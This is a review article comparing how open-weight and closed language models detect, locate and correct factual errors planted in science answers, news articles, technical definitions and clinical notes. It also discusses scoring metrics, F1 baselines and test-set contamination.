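# Finding and Fixing Factual Errors in Supplied Text: How Open and Closed Language Models Compare

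## What finding and fixing a factual error involves, and how it is scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write from very large amounts of text. People now give these programs documents to summarize, translate, check or answer questions about. Some of those documents contain factual errors, or false statements. For example, a clinical note may name a drug that does not treat the patient's disease, or a news article may give the wrong year. Editors, referees and pharmacists have long found and corrected such errors. Since about 2018, computer scientists have also studied, on a large scale, how much of this work software can do.

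The sentence "The Amazon are the longest river in the world", an example from Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, contains both a language error and a factual error. Anyone who knows English can change "are" to "is", but changing "Amazon" to "Nile" requires knowledge of geography. According to Thorne and Vlachos (2020) in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, a factual correction has to change the intended meaning, whereas a grammar correction preserves it.

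A factual error in supplied text is also different from a false statement that the model makes up, which researchers usually call a hallucination. People and models make different kinds of errors. In 234 correction notices from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, Iwamoto and colleagues counted 49 cases in which the writer had chosen a wrong character with the right sound, got the number of digits wrong, or named the wrong unit or period. They found only one such case among 620 false answers written by language models. A model can also repeat someone else's error without adding any of its own, as when a summary copies a wrong date from its source. Such a summary is faithful but not factual in the terms of *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), which defines faithfulness as agreement with the source document and factuality as agreement with the world.

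How hard an error is to catch depends a good deal on where the evidence against it lies. If an article reports that profits fell from three million to five million, the sentence contradicts itself. If it says that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, the text may contain no sign of a mistake, and only a reader who knows or looks up the year (1990) will object. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted their test cases this way and found that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, did much better on errors that the surrounding text revealed than on errors that required knowledge of the world. The two categories are not sharply separated. The researchers mention a record for the heaviest person given as 635 grams, which a reader would doubt even if no other sentence contradicted it. Test designers can also favor one kind of error. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had medical students plant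 errors in real hospital notes and required each error to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A high score on notes like these is stronger evidence of careful reading than of medical knowledge.

### From checking claims to correcting them

Much of the field's method goes back to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 short claims about topics on Wikipedia. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages, wrote single-fact claims from them, and then altered the claims by negating them, swapping a name or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted, or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. The paper's first system chose the right label 50.91% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, and had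 both the right label and the right evidence 31.87% of the time. A public competition followed in the same year and required systems to return each verdict together with the sentences it was based on (*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, 2018).

The altered claims carried traces of the alteration. Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that negated claims were so often the refuted ones that a system reading only the claim did as well as one that also read the evidence, according to *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022). Any test that relies on planted errors runs this risk, because a model may recognize signs of alteration without checking the facts. Later versions, listed in *CFEVER* (2024), added claims written to fool existing systems (2019) and evidence in tables (2021).

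FEVER's labels apply to whole claims, so they do not show which words are wrong or what should replace them. Thorne and Vlachos used the unaltered sentences behind some 65,000 FEVER claims as reference corrections. They required a correction to be intelligible, to be supported by the evidence, and to address the actual error. Without the last requirement, a system could change "France is in South America" to "France is a republic", which is true and well supported but does not fix the location. The correction they want is "France is in Europe".

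Their main systems blanked out suspect words in a claim and then filled the gaps using Wikipedia passages. If the blanking step missed the error, later steps could not fix it. For example, given the claim that *Ghost* came out in 1994, one system blanked almost every word except the year, which was wrong. A model trained directly on pairs of claims and corrections did better. Human raters accepted 68.9% of its corrections when it received the right evidence, but only 48.9% when it used retrieved passages. In *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered the blanking step the bottleneck. They removed it by creating false versions of true claims and training a model to correct them in a single step.

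### Three steps, and how their success rates combine

Most studies now divide the work into detection, localization and correction. *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025), a set of Japanese and English clinical texts, illustrates this with a text about a 26-year-old man who confuses pink with light blue and whose brother has similar trouble. The text wrongly says that the diagnostic workup was a test of binocular vision. Detection means saying that the text contains an error, localization means pointing to the sentence about the binocular test, and correction means writing that the man had a colour vision test, which confirmed red-green colour blindness. The names vary between studies, but the order is much the same; *Mis-prompt* (2025), for instance, has detection, identification, correction and guidance.

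If a fix counts only when the model has also noticed and located the error, the share of all errors that end up fixed is a product:

end-to-end correction = P(detect) × P(locate, given detected) × P(fix, given located)

Losses therefore compound. A model that succeeds nine times in ten at every step repairs only 73% of the errors.

The identity holds when all three rates come from the same run and each step counts only the errors that passed the previous step. Many published figures do not meet this condition. For example, Wang and colleagues show the model which words are wrong before asking for a correction, so their correction rate includes errors that the model might not have found unaided. Those errors are probably also harder than average to fix, so multiplying that rate by a detection rate from a separate test is unsafe. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) provides an extreme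 example, in which models checked their own answers to school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, recognized 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but fixed 29% of them when the prompt told it to verify and correct its work. If the identity held, the share fixed could not exceed 10%. Li attributes the difference to some models solving the problem afresh and replacing the mistake without recognizing it.

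### A worked example

Suppose a model reads 200 texts, 100 of which contain one error each. It flags 80 of the faulty texts and 30 of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains an error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Text is correct | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 110, or 0.73. Recall is the share of errors that the model flags, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write F1 in terms of counts as (2 × correct flags) / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses). Here that is 160 / (160 + 30 + 20), or 0.76.

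Now suppose the model points to the right sentence in 65 of the 80 texts and writes a true replacement in 45 of those. The end-to-end correction rate is 45 out of 100, or 45%, which matches the identity's product, 80/100 × 65/80 × 45/65. The conditional correction rate, which leaves out the 20 errors the model missed, is 45 out of 80, or 56%. Among located errors, the rate is 45 out of 65, or 69%. These figures all describe one model on one test, so a reader who sees "69% of errors corrected" in one study and "45%" in another cannot compare them without knowing the denominators.

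An F1 of 0.76 is not far above the 0.67 that a program with no skill can get by flagging every text. Such a program finds all 100 errors and raises 100 false alarms, so its F1 is 200 / 300. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything is the best policy for any classifier that cannot tell the cases apart. If such a classifier flags texts at random, its expected F1 rises with the number of flags, from 0.33 after 50 flags to 0.50 after 100 and 0.67 after all 200. The baseline also depends on how common errors are. If a share b of the texts contains an error, flagging everything scores 2b / (1 + b). In Iwase and colleagues' collections, a little over half the texts contain an error, and the baseline is 0.713 in Japanese and 0.693 in English. Of the 17 model configurations they tested, eight scored below the baseline in Japanese and three in English.

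### Misses and false alarms

A miss leaves the error in the text, and the harm depends on who relies on it next. Iwamoto and colleagues single out newspapers and teaching materials, where an overlooked error reaches many people. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, and if the model also rewrites the text, it can introduce an error. In one correct note from the English part of MedRECT, a patient was diagnosed with dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, after routine blood tests came back normal. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both flagged the sentence and added raised muscle enzymes, a laboratory result that was not in the original sentence.

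F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad in practice. In the worked example, the model leaves 20 misses and 30 false alarms. Flagging everything, which amounts to having a person check every text, leaves no misses and 100 false alarms. If only these two kinds of error count, using the model is better than checking everything by hand as long as a miss is less than three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The model is therefore probably suitable for checking the spelling of names but not for checking drug doses.

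Test sets also tend to contain far more errors than ordinary documents, so precision and F1 from a balanced test do not carry over to ordinary use. If the same model read 10,000 texts of which 100 were faulty, it would still catch 80 errors, but at the same false-alarm rate of 30% it would also flag 2,970 clean texts. Fewer than 3 flags in 100 would then be real. Recall should still hold, at least in principle, and the share of clean texts flagged is a more useful guide to ordinary use than precision or F1.

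### Grading a correction

Detection is simple to score because the answer is yes or no. Localization is nearly as simple. Researchers ask for the number of the sentence that contains the error, or they measure how much the words the model marks overlap with the words that are wrong. Corrections are harder to score because there are many ways to write a true sentence.

Exact match accepts a correction only if it is identical to the reference. It suits corrections that are a single name or number, but it rejects synonyms. In one MEDEC note, the reference diagnosis is Bruton agammaglobulinemia, and several models answered X-linked agammaglobulinemia, another name for the same disease.

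Word-overlap scores give partial credit. The most common is ROUGE-1, the F1 of the words that the correction and the reference share. It can score an uncorrected sentence above a corrected one. In a MedRECT example, the reference is "Itraconazole is prescribed after physical exam", and the faulty text has the wrong drug, doxycycline, in place of itraconazole. A model that changes nothing shares five of six words with the reference and scores 0.83, while a model that writes "He receives itraconazole" has the right drug but shares only one word and scores 0.22. SARI, a score from research on sentence simplification, reduces this problem by also using the input to check which words the model kept, deleted and added. Thorne and Vlachos found that SARI and ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, each correlated at 0.91 with human judgements of whether the error was corrected. The single-word version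 of BLEU, a score from machine translation, correlated at only 0.05.

Embedding scores compare meanings instead of spellings. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, pairs it with the closest word in the other sentence and averages the similarities. BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings of text. Both handle paraphrase better, but words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar numbers even when swapping them reverses the facts, and Wang and colleagues found BERTScores above 0.85 for factually inverted answers. These scores are still widely used. *MedErrBench* (2026) reports ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT side by side, while *MedGuards* (2026) adds a measure of medical consistency and terminology because the general scores miss them. Averages of such scores also depend on which cases are counted, which the averages themselves don't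 show. Iwase and colleagues enter a zero for every missed error, whereas Ben Abacha and colleagues score only the cases where a model offered a correction.

All of these methods rely on a reference, usually just one, and a good answer can differ from it. In another MedRECT case, a woman with advanced cancer tells her doctor that she wants to "end it all". In the reference correction, the doctor invites her to say more about her feelings. In GPT-5's correction, the doctor first assesses the risk of suicide, which is medically defensible but doesn't match the reference text well.

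Human judges can recognize such an answer, but they cost money. Thorne and Vlachos had four people rate 200 outputs per system, and the raters agreed closely on simple encyclopedic claims. Doctors agree less about clinical notes. For one MEDEC note whose reference correction was a referral for endoscopy, one doctor called for a test for human papillomavirus and the other saw no error. A language model is a cheap and quick judge, but it needs the same skill that is being tested. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was only slightly better than chance at picking which of two scientific answers was true. Stronger judges have appeared since, but a study that uses one still needs to check a sample of its verdicts against human verdicts.

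### Open-weight and closed models

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, even if the training data stays secret. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it privately, keep one version unchanged for years and train it further. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a host, which can change or withdraw it. OpenAI offers both kinds, and Iwase and colleagues tested its closed GPT-5 beside its open-weight gpt-oss models. They also trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on examples of medical error correction and released the result for others to run, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

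Closed models are also harder to compare by size. Ben Abacha and colleagues had to take the parameter counts of several of them from press articles and wrote that they could not vouch for the figures. The open and closed models in a comparison often differ in other ways too. Iwamoto and colleagues, for instance, compared GPT-5.4 with open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the large gap they found may be due more to size than to whether the weights are public.

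## Errors planted in answers to science questions

ReFACT is a set of 1,001 science questions, each with an answer and a copy of that answer containing a planted error. Wang and colleagues built it from r/AskScience, a Reddit forum with more than 23 million members, where people ask questions such as why there are no saltwater amphibians, and other members answer and vote. The researchers tested nine models on detecting, locating and correcting the errors.

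The researchers took the highest-rated answer to each well-rated question and kept question-and-answer pairs of 500 to 1,000 characters, which left 10,282 pairs. Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, then planted errors in two ways. For a negation, it identified the factual sentences, wrote a reversed version of each and chose the most plausible one, so that "lose ability" might become "gain ability". For a swap, it chose a technical term, preferably one not in the question, and replaced it with a different term, along with later references to it. A separate program removed swaps in which the new term was only a synonym.

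Three people checked each altered answer, and the researchers kept it if at least two of them found it coherent, relevant and false. Only 58% of the last batch of 400 passed. Pairs of checkers agreed 72.56% of the time, so some of the kept answers are probably debatable. The final set has 527 negations and 474 swaps. The altered answers also could not contradict themselves, so ReFACT should test knowledge more, and careful reading less, than the MEDEC hospital notes do.

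### From "your RNA" back to "your DNA"

In one item, Gemma changed "your DNA" to "your RNA", a related molecule. In the detection task, a model receives the question with one answer and determines whether the answer contains false material. It does the same for the original answer, so false alarms count against it. In a second version, the model receives both answers in random order and picks the false one.

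For localization, the model must return "your RNA" everywhere it replaces the original term. Wang and colleagues report that 16.5% of the items have more than one wrong passage. Only swaps produce such items, so about a third of the swaps have more than one wrong passage. If the error is a negation, the model must return the altered sentence. Besides accuracy, the researchers report intersection over union, which is the amount of text shared by the model's selection and the true error, divided by the total amount of text in either. Counted in words, marking "your RNA strands" when only "your RNA" is wrong would score 2/3.

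In the correction task, the model is told which words are wrong and has to supply the correct words, here "your DNA". The researchers left negations out of this task because early trials suggested that they were easy to undo, so the correction scores cover only swaps.

The localization prompts also tell the model that the answer contains an error. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026), which discusses planting errors in physics papers, calls this a search problem with a guaranteed target. A model can name the most suspicious phrase in an answer it would otherwise have judged correct. ReFACT's localization scores are therefore probably higher than they would be if the model first had to decide whether there was an error.

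### An open model level with GPT-4o

Seven of the nine models were open-weight, from Google's Gemma 3 series (1 to 27 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). The other two were OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. These are the scores of GPT-4o and the largest model in each open series:

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
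| Judging one answer, accuracy | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Judging one answer, F1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Choosing between two answers, accuracy | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Choosing between two answers, F1 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Locating a negation, accuracy | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Locating a negation, overlap | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Locating a swapped term, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Locating a swapped term, overlap | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
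| Restoring the original term, exact match | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Average accuracy | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Gemma-3-27B judged single answers better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o restored slightly more of the swapped terms. The difference in restored terms may be luck, since four points on 474 swaps is about 19 terms. The difference in judging is harder to attribute to luck because it rests on about 2,000 verdicts. Overall, this test shows no clear gap between the best open model and the closed one. An older Gemma model wrote the errors, which complicates the comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may favor their own text, but it isn't obvious whether a related model would find these errors easier or harder to spot.

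The models also differ in how often they raise false alarms, which the accuracy figures don't show. If F1 refers to the corrupted answers, as is usual, accuracy and F1 together imply that GPT-4o flagged about 67% of the corrupted answers and 33% of the originals. Gemma-3-27B flagged about 75% and 33%, and Llama-3.3-70B about 89% and 55%. Llama has the highest F1 of the three, but someone using it to check answers would get a warning on more than half of the correct ones.

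The paper's overall accuracy of around 50% is an average over five tasks, so it doesn't mean that the models perform at chance. Guessing gets half the answers right on the two judging tasks but almost none when the model has to supply a missing technical term, so the scores need adjusting for chance to show which step is hardest. GPT-4o's score of 0.67 on single answers is well above chance but far too low for it to check facts alone.

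All three models in the table were worse at locating swapped terms than negations. Wang and colleagues think that negations can be detected partly from sentence structure, whereas noticing that RNA should be DNA takes knowledge of the subject. Llama-3.3-70B was the best of the three at locating negations and by far the worst at locating swaps. But its overlap score on swaps is much closer to Gemma's than its accuracy is, so part of its low accuracy may come from how its answers were scored.

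### Two answers side by side

Six of the nine models were less accurate at choosing between two answers than at judging a single answer, and accuracy at choosing ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 across all nine. This is surprising because the two versions are nearly identical, so comparing them shows the model exactly which words are in dispute, and it only has to decide which version is right.

GPT-4o, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B all did worse at picking the corrupted version from a pair than they would be expected to do by judging each version separately. Suppose a model flags a share t of the corrupted answers and a share f of the originals. Its accuracy on single answers is then (1 + t − f) / 2. If it judged the two versions in a pair separately, picking the one it flagged and guessing if it flagged both or neither, its expected accuracy would be the same. GPT-4o could therefore have scored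 about 0.67 in the comparison, but it scored 0.60. Gemma-3-27B fell from 0.71 on single answers to 0.56 in the comparison, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.67 to 0.50.

So the models had useful information about the separate answers that they failed to use when they were given both. They may have favored an answer because it came first, or because it came second. Llama's F1 of 0.39 fits this explanation, because guessing without such a preference would give about 0.50. Based on this result, Wang and colleagues caution researchers who use language models to choose the more factual of two texts. At least for these models, asking about each text separately would have worked better.

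### Wrong guesses and model size

Wang and colleagues also examined 5,826 cases in which a model marked the wrong words. In 61% of them, the marked passage was unrelated to the planted error. They call this salient distractor selection, meaning the model picks something that stands out in the answer but is not the mistake. The share was similar for negations (62.6%) and swaps (61.0%), and changing the prompt did not fix the problem.

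Scores tend to rise with size in both open series. Small models often failed to locate any swapped terms, while Gemma-3-27B located 46% of them. The share of unrelated guesses fell only from 67% in models with 1 billion parameters to 61% at 70 billion. Still, the evidence does not support a claim as strong as Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models lack a grasp of meaning, a problem that "scaling alone cannot resolve". The lowest score among the nine for judging single answers was 0.49, no better than guessing, and the lowest for restoring terms was zero.

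The 67% and 61% are also shares of wrong guesses, and larger models make fewer wrong guesses. Llama-3.3-70B mislocated 31% of the negations. If 61% of those guesses were unrelated to the error, it pointed at irrelevant text in about 19% of cases. A small model that located only one negation in ten, with 67% of its misses unrelated, would point at irrelevant text in 60% of cases. The larger model would then make this mistake far less often, even though the mistake makes up a similar share of its misses. A similar share across model sizes is also roughly what one would expect if a model that doesn't know which term is wrong has to name something anyway.

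Gemma-3-27B beat the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on most tasks, so size is not the only factor. The study does not cover models with more than 70 billion parameters. Its nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none writes out long reasoning before answering, though reasoning modes do help on clinical text.

Exact-match grading probably makes the correction scores too low. In the item about saltwater amphibians, the original answer says that the crab-eating frog keeps an "osmotic equilibrium" with its surroundings, and the corrupted copy changes this to "osmotic disequilibrium". A model that wrote "osmotic balance" would fix the error but receive no credit. Memorization could instead raise the scores, because the original answers have been on a public website for years and a model that saw them in training may remember the missing term. The originals are also only well-rated forum posts.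 If one contains a mistake of its own, a model that flags it is counted as raising a false alarm.

### Newer models on news and technical definitions

Results for models from 2026 come from other kinds of text. Iwamoto and colleagues planted errors in Nikkei newspaper articles from December 2020, modelled on mistakes in the newspaper's correction notices. They swapped names, shifted years by up to five, and changed digits and units. Of the 1,200 test articles, 100 had no planted errors, so marking words in every article would produce false alarms. The researchers gave each model six worked examples and asked it to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. They also trained the two small open models on about 69,000 further articles, with and without planted errors.

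| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 38.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B | 45.0% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B, trained for the task | 49.2% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| Gemma-4-8B | 51.6% | 8.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemma-4-8B, trained for the task | 56.7% | 21.1% | 30.8% |

GPT-5.4 was usually right when it marked a word as wrong, but it missed about six in ten of the wrong words. A perfect score was out of reach because some errors would be hard for even a well-informed reader to catch, and 30 of the replacements had left the article true. Training more than tripled the Qwen model's F1 and doubled the Gemma model's. Some of this gain may come from learning what a replaced word looks like. The trained Qwen model did better than GPT-5.4 when the new word was odd enough to stand out without any knowledge of the facts. Such clues are a weakness in the test, and researchers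 found the same weakness in FEVER's negated claims.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found the opposite problem, too many objections, when they tested five closed models on definitions from an international software engineering standard. They falsified 4,618 definitions, 2,678 by deleting a phrase and 1,940 by replacing words with related ones. One deletion changed the definition of a hyperparameter from a variable that defines "the structure of a neural network" to one that defines "the structure". The models had to say whether each definition, genuine or falsified, was correct.

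Ejaz and colleagues expected the models to accept nearly all the genuine definitions, which they had probably seen in training, and to struggle with the falsified ones. All five did the reverse. Four (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6) tended to look for reasons to reject a definition, and sometimes made them up. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient and often accepted a definition after noticing a problem with it. Having the models write out their reasoning did not reliably help.

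The high detection rates call for some caution. One falsified definition describes an ontology as the "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which a careful reader might reject for its awkwardness alone. Many of the shortened definitions are vague and not exactly false, and how much precision a definition needs is partly a matter of taste. These problems don't easily explain why models also rejected genuine definitions. Together with the Nikkei results, those rejections suggest that the balance between misses and false alarms depends heavily on the task. Models readily found fault when asked to judge one short definition, while GPT-5.4 missed most errors when reading whole articles.

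### Correcting whole answers with search results

In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) built VELI5, a set of 17,522 items, from another Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. Half the answers are the top-rated ones that people wrote, including any mistakes, and half are false answers that the open-weight model Mixtral-8x22B wrote on request. The aim is to make the whole answer true rather than to find a single altered phrase.

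The paper's method, FactCorrector, splits an answer into separate claims and runs a web search for each. A language model then estimates whether each search result supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the results agree with one another. The method uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each claim is true. It treats claims below 0.5 as false and those at exactly 0.5 as unverified. A model rewrites the answer using the list of doubtful claims and the evidence against them, and the process repeats as long as the score improves.

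Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared this with asking a model to correct the answer from its own knowledge. They used four open-weight models and 200 test items, and measured factual precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that search results support.

| Model | Original answer | Corrected from own knowledge | Corrected by FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
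| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

For three of the four models, searching added almost nothing to what the model could do from memory. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar Reddit answers in training. Correcting from memory worked poorly on other text. When gpt-oss-120b corrected history answers that were already at least about 89% accurate, their precision fell by roughly two fifths, while FactCorrector left it about the same. Some corrections were much longer than the originals, which gave the models more chances to add unsupported claims.

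The scores in the table are also less independent than they look, because the model that corrected each answer also graded it, using the same search-based procedure that had picked out the doubtful claims. The original answers are identical in every row, but their scores range from 0.62 to 0.78 depending on the grader. That spread of 0.16 is close to FactCorrector's average gain of 0.21. Removing claims that nobody could verify can also raise an answer's precision.

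Models asked to correct a statement often change it even when it is already true. The researchers gave the models 100 true claims and asked for corrections. When the models worked from memory, a separate judge model rated the result equivalent to the original in only 30% of cases for Mixtral and 17% for Llama and Granite. With FactCorrector, the figures were 87% for Mixtral, 60% for Llama and 78% for Granite. Not every change was an error, since a rewrite may only add detail.

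In the other check, people compared 30 answers from VELI5 with FactCorrector's versions. They judged that it had fixed 67.4% of the false claims, preserved 60.9% of the true ones, and failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones. The average answer had 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones, so the method fixed about one and a half errors per answer and lost more than one true statement.

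## Errors planted in clinical notes

Most studies of errors in clinical notes use MEDEC, a collection of 3,848 texts that Ben Abacha and colleagues built. Each text is either correct or contains exactly one error, in the diagnosis, the next step in managing the patient, the treatment, the choice of drug or the organism causing an infection. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, also includes MEDEC.

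Most of the texts (3,360) began as medical board exam questions, which describe a patient and ask for, say, the most likely diagnosis. Annotators with medical training wrote the right answer into the description to make a correct note, or one of the wrong options to make a faulty one. The other 488 are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Half of these contain a planted error, a term similar to the correct one but wrong.

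In one exam-based note, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The examination finds a double beat at the tip of the heart and no murmur, but the note's diagnosis is aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The reference correction is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Two doctors and four OpenAI models made this correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, detected the inconsistency but kept the wrong diagnosis and rewrote the sentence about murmurs to give the patient the murmur that aortic stenosis usually causes.

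### The first models and two doctors

Ben Abacha and colleagues ran their first tests in late 2024. They told each model that the text was either correct or contained one error, and asked for the number of the faulty sentence and a corrected version. Of the 925 test texts, 475 contain an error, so a program that flags everything would be right 51% of the time. Localization accuracy also counts correct texts that the model leaves alone. The correction score is the average of ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT.

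| | Detection accuracy | Localization accuracy | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| o1-mini | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| o1-preview | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3 (7 billion parameters, open-weight) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Doctor 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
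| Doctor 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The paper reports a combined correction score of 0.47 for GPT-4o, but the three components average 0.56. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) also gives 0.56.

Both doctors were better than every model at detecting errors, though Doctor 2 was only slightly better. Together they reviewed 569 of the texts, including 242 that both of them reviewed. On those 242, according to Ahmed and colleagues, they agreed about whether there was an error 69% of the time and about which sentence was faulty 58% of the time. Because they disagreed this often, their scores are a rough benchmark for the models.

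Claude's detection accuracy is only slightly higher than that of OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the two models make different mistakes. Ben Abacha and colleagues report the share of errors caught for each error type, and the rate of false alarms can be calculated from these figures and overall accuracy. Claude caught about 63% of the errors and flagged 22% of the correct texts. o1-preview caught 95% of the errors and pointed to the right sentence in 83% of the faulty texts, but it also flagged 62% of the correct ones. The two models would therefore be useful for quite different jobs.

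### Why Claude scored 0.28 on correction

In the table, Claude does well at finding errors and poorly at correcting them, but the correction score measures likeness to one reference sentence, so it doesn't show that Claude couldn't fix the errors. Claude tended to add an explanation, which lowers the score. In the note about the boy with Bruton agammaglobulinemia, it gave the right disease under its other name, then discussed the patient's sex, family history and laboratory results. A model that reproduced a ten-word reference perfectly and added eighty words of explanation that shared nothing with it would get a ROUGE-1 of 2 × 10 / (10 + 90), or 0.20, close to Claude's average of 0.23.

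Doctor 1 also wrote longer corrections than Doctor 2 and scored 0.45, less than GPT-4o-mini. Few people would conclude from this that GPT-4o-mini knows more medicine than the doctor. Claude may still have been worse at correcting than o1-preview, as the baseball case suggests, but the gap between their scores, 0.28 and 0.70, is a poor measure of how much worse.

The score can also be high for a wrong answer, as in the doxycycline example from MedRECT. In a case from *MedGuards*, a correction that wrongly names hepatitis A instead of *Schistosoma mansoni*, a parasitic worm, gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.80. That is higher than the 0.69 average for o1-preview, the best model in the table at correction.

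### Exam questions on the open web

The questions behind the exam-based notes are also public. o1-preview detected errors with 73% accuracy on these notes and 58% on the private hospital notes, and Ben Abacha and colleagues suspect that its training data included the exam material. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude did better on the hospital notes (75%) than on the exam notes (68%). Doctor 1, who presumably hadn't memorized the questions, located errors with 77% accuracy in the exam notes and 42% in the hospital notes.

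The risk is greater for systems that look things up. *WangLab at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (Toma, Xie and colleagues) describes the system that placed first among seventeen teams on MEDEC in 2024 in detection, localization and correction. For the exam-based notes, it searched collections of medical exam questions. Its correction score was 0.789, well above o1-preview's. But one of those collections was MedQA, which the notes were drawn from, and *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) warns that this overlap may have inflated the result. A search that finds the original question also finds its answer. A hospital has no such collection for its own patients, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system would do in ordinary use.

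### Showing the model similar notes

Ahmed and colleagues tested a more careful form of retrieval on nine closed models, including GPT-5. They converted each MEDEC training note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test note, they added the ten training notes with the closest lists to the prompt, together with their errors and corrections. The collection they searched contained no test notes. For comparison, they ran each model with no examples and with ten random ones.

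| Model | Detection, no examples → ten similar notes | Localization | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| o1-mini | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.28 → 0.35 |
| o4-mini | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.56 → 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
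| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.41 |

With similar notes as examples, every model improved at detection and localization, mostly by a few points. Random examples accounted for part of the gain, raising GPT-5's detection score from 0.68 to 0.71, and similar notes raised it further. Random examples slightly lowered GPT-4.1's correction score, while similar ones raised it. GPT-4.1 also flagged 21% of correct notes when given similar notes, down from 28% without examples.

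Ahmed and colleagues think retrieval helped partly by showing the models how hospital staff abbreviate. This is hard to reconcile with their setup, since MEDEC's training notes all come from exam questions. The retrieved notes may instead have shown the models what kind of mistake the annotators planted and how they worded the corrections.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 make very different errors, although their results in the table look similar. With similar notes in the prompt, GPT-5 caught about 95% of the errors, located 87% and flagged 48% of the correct notes. GPT-4.1 caught 67%, located 62% and flagged 21%. If only one note in a hundred contained an error, GPT-5 would raise roughly 50 false alarms for each error it caught, and GPT-4.1 about 31.

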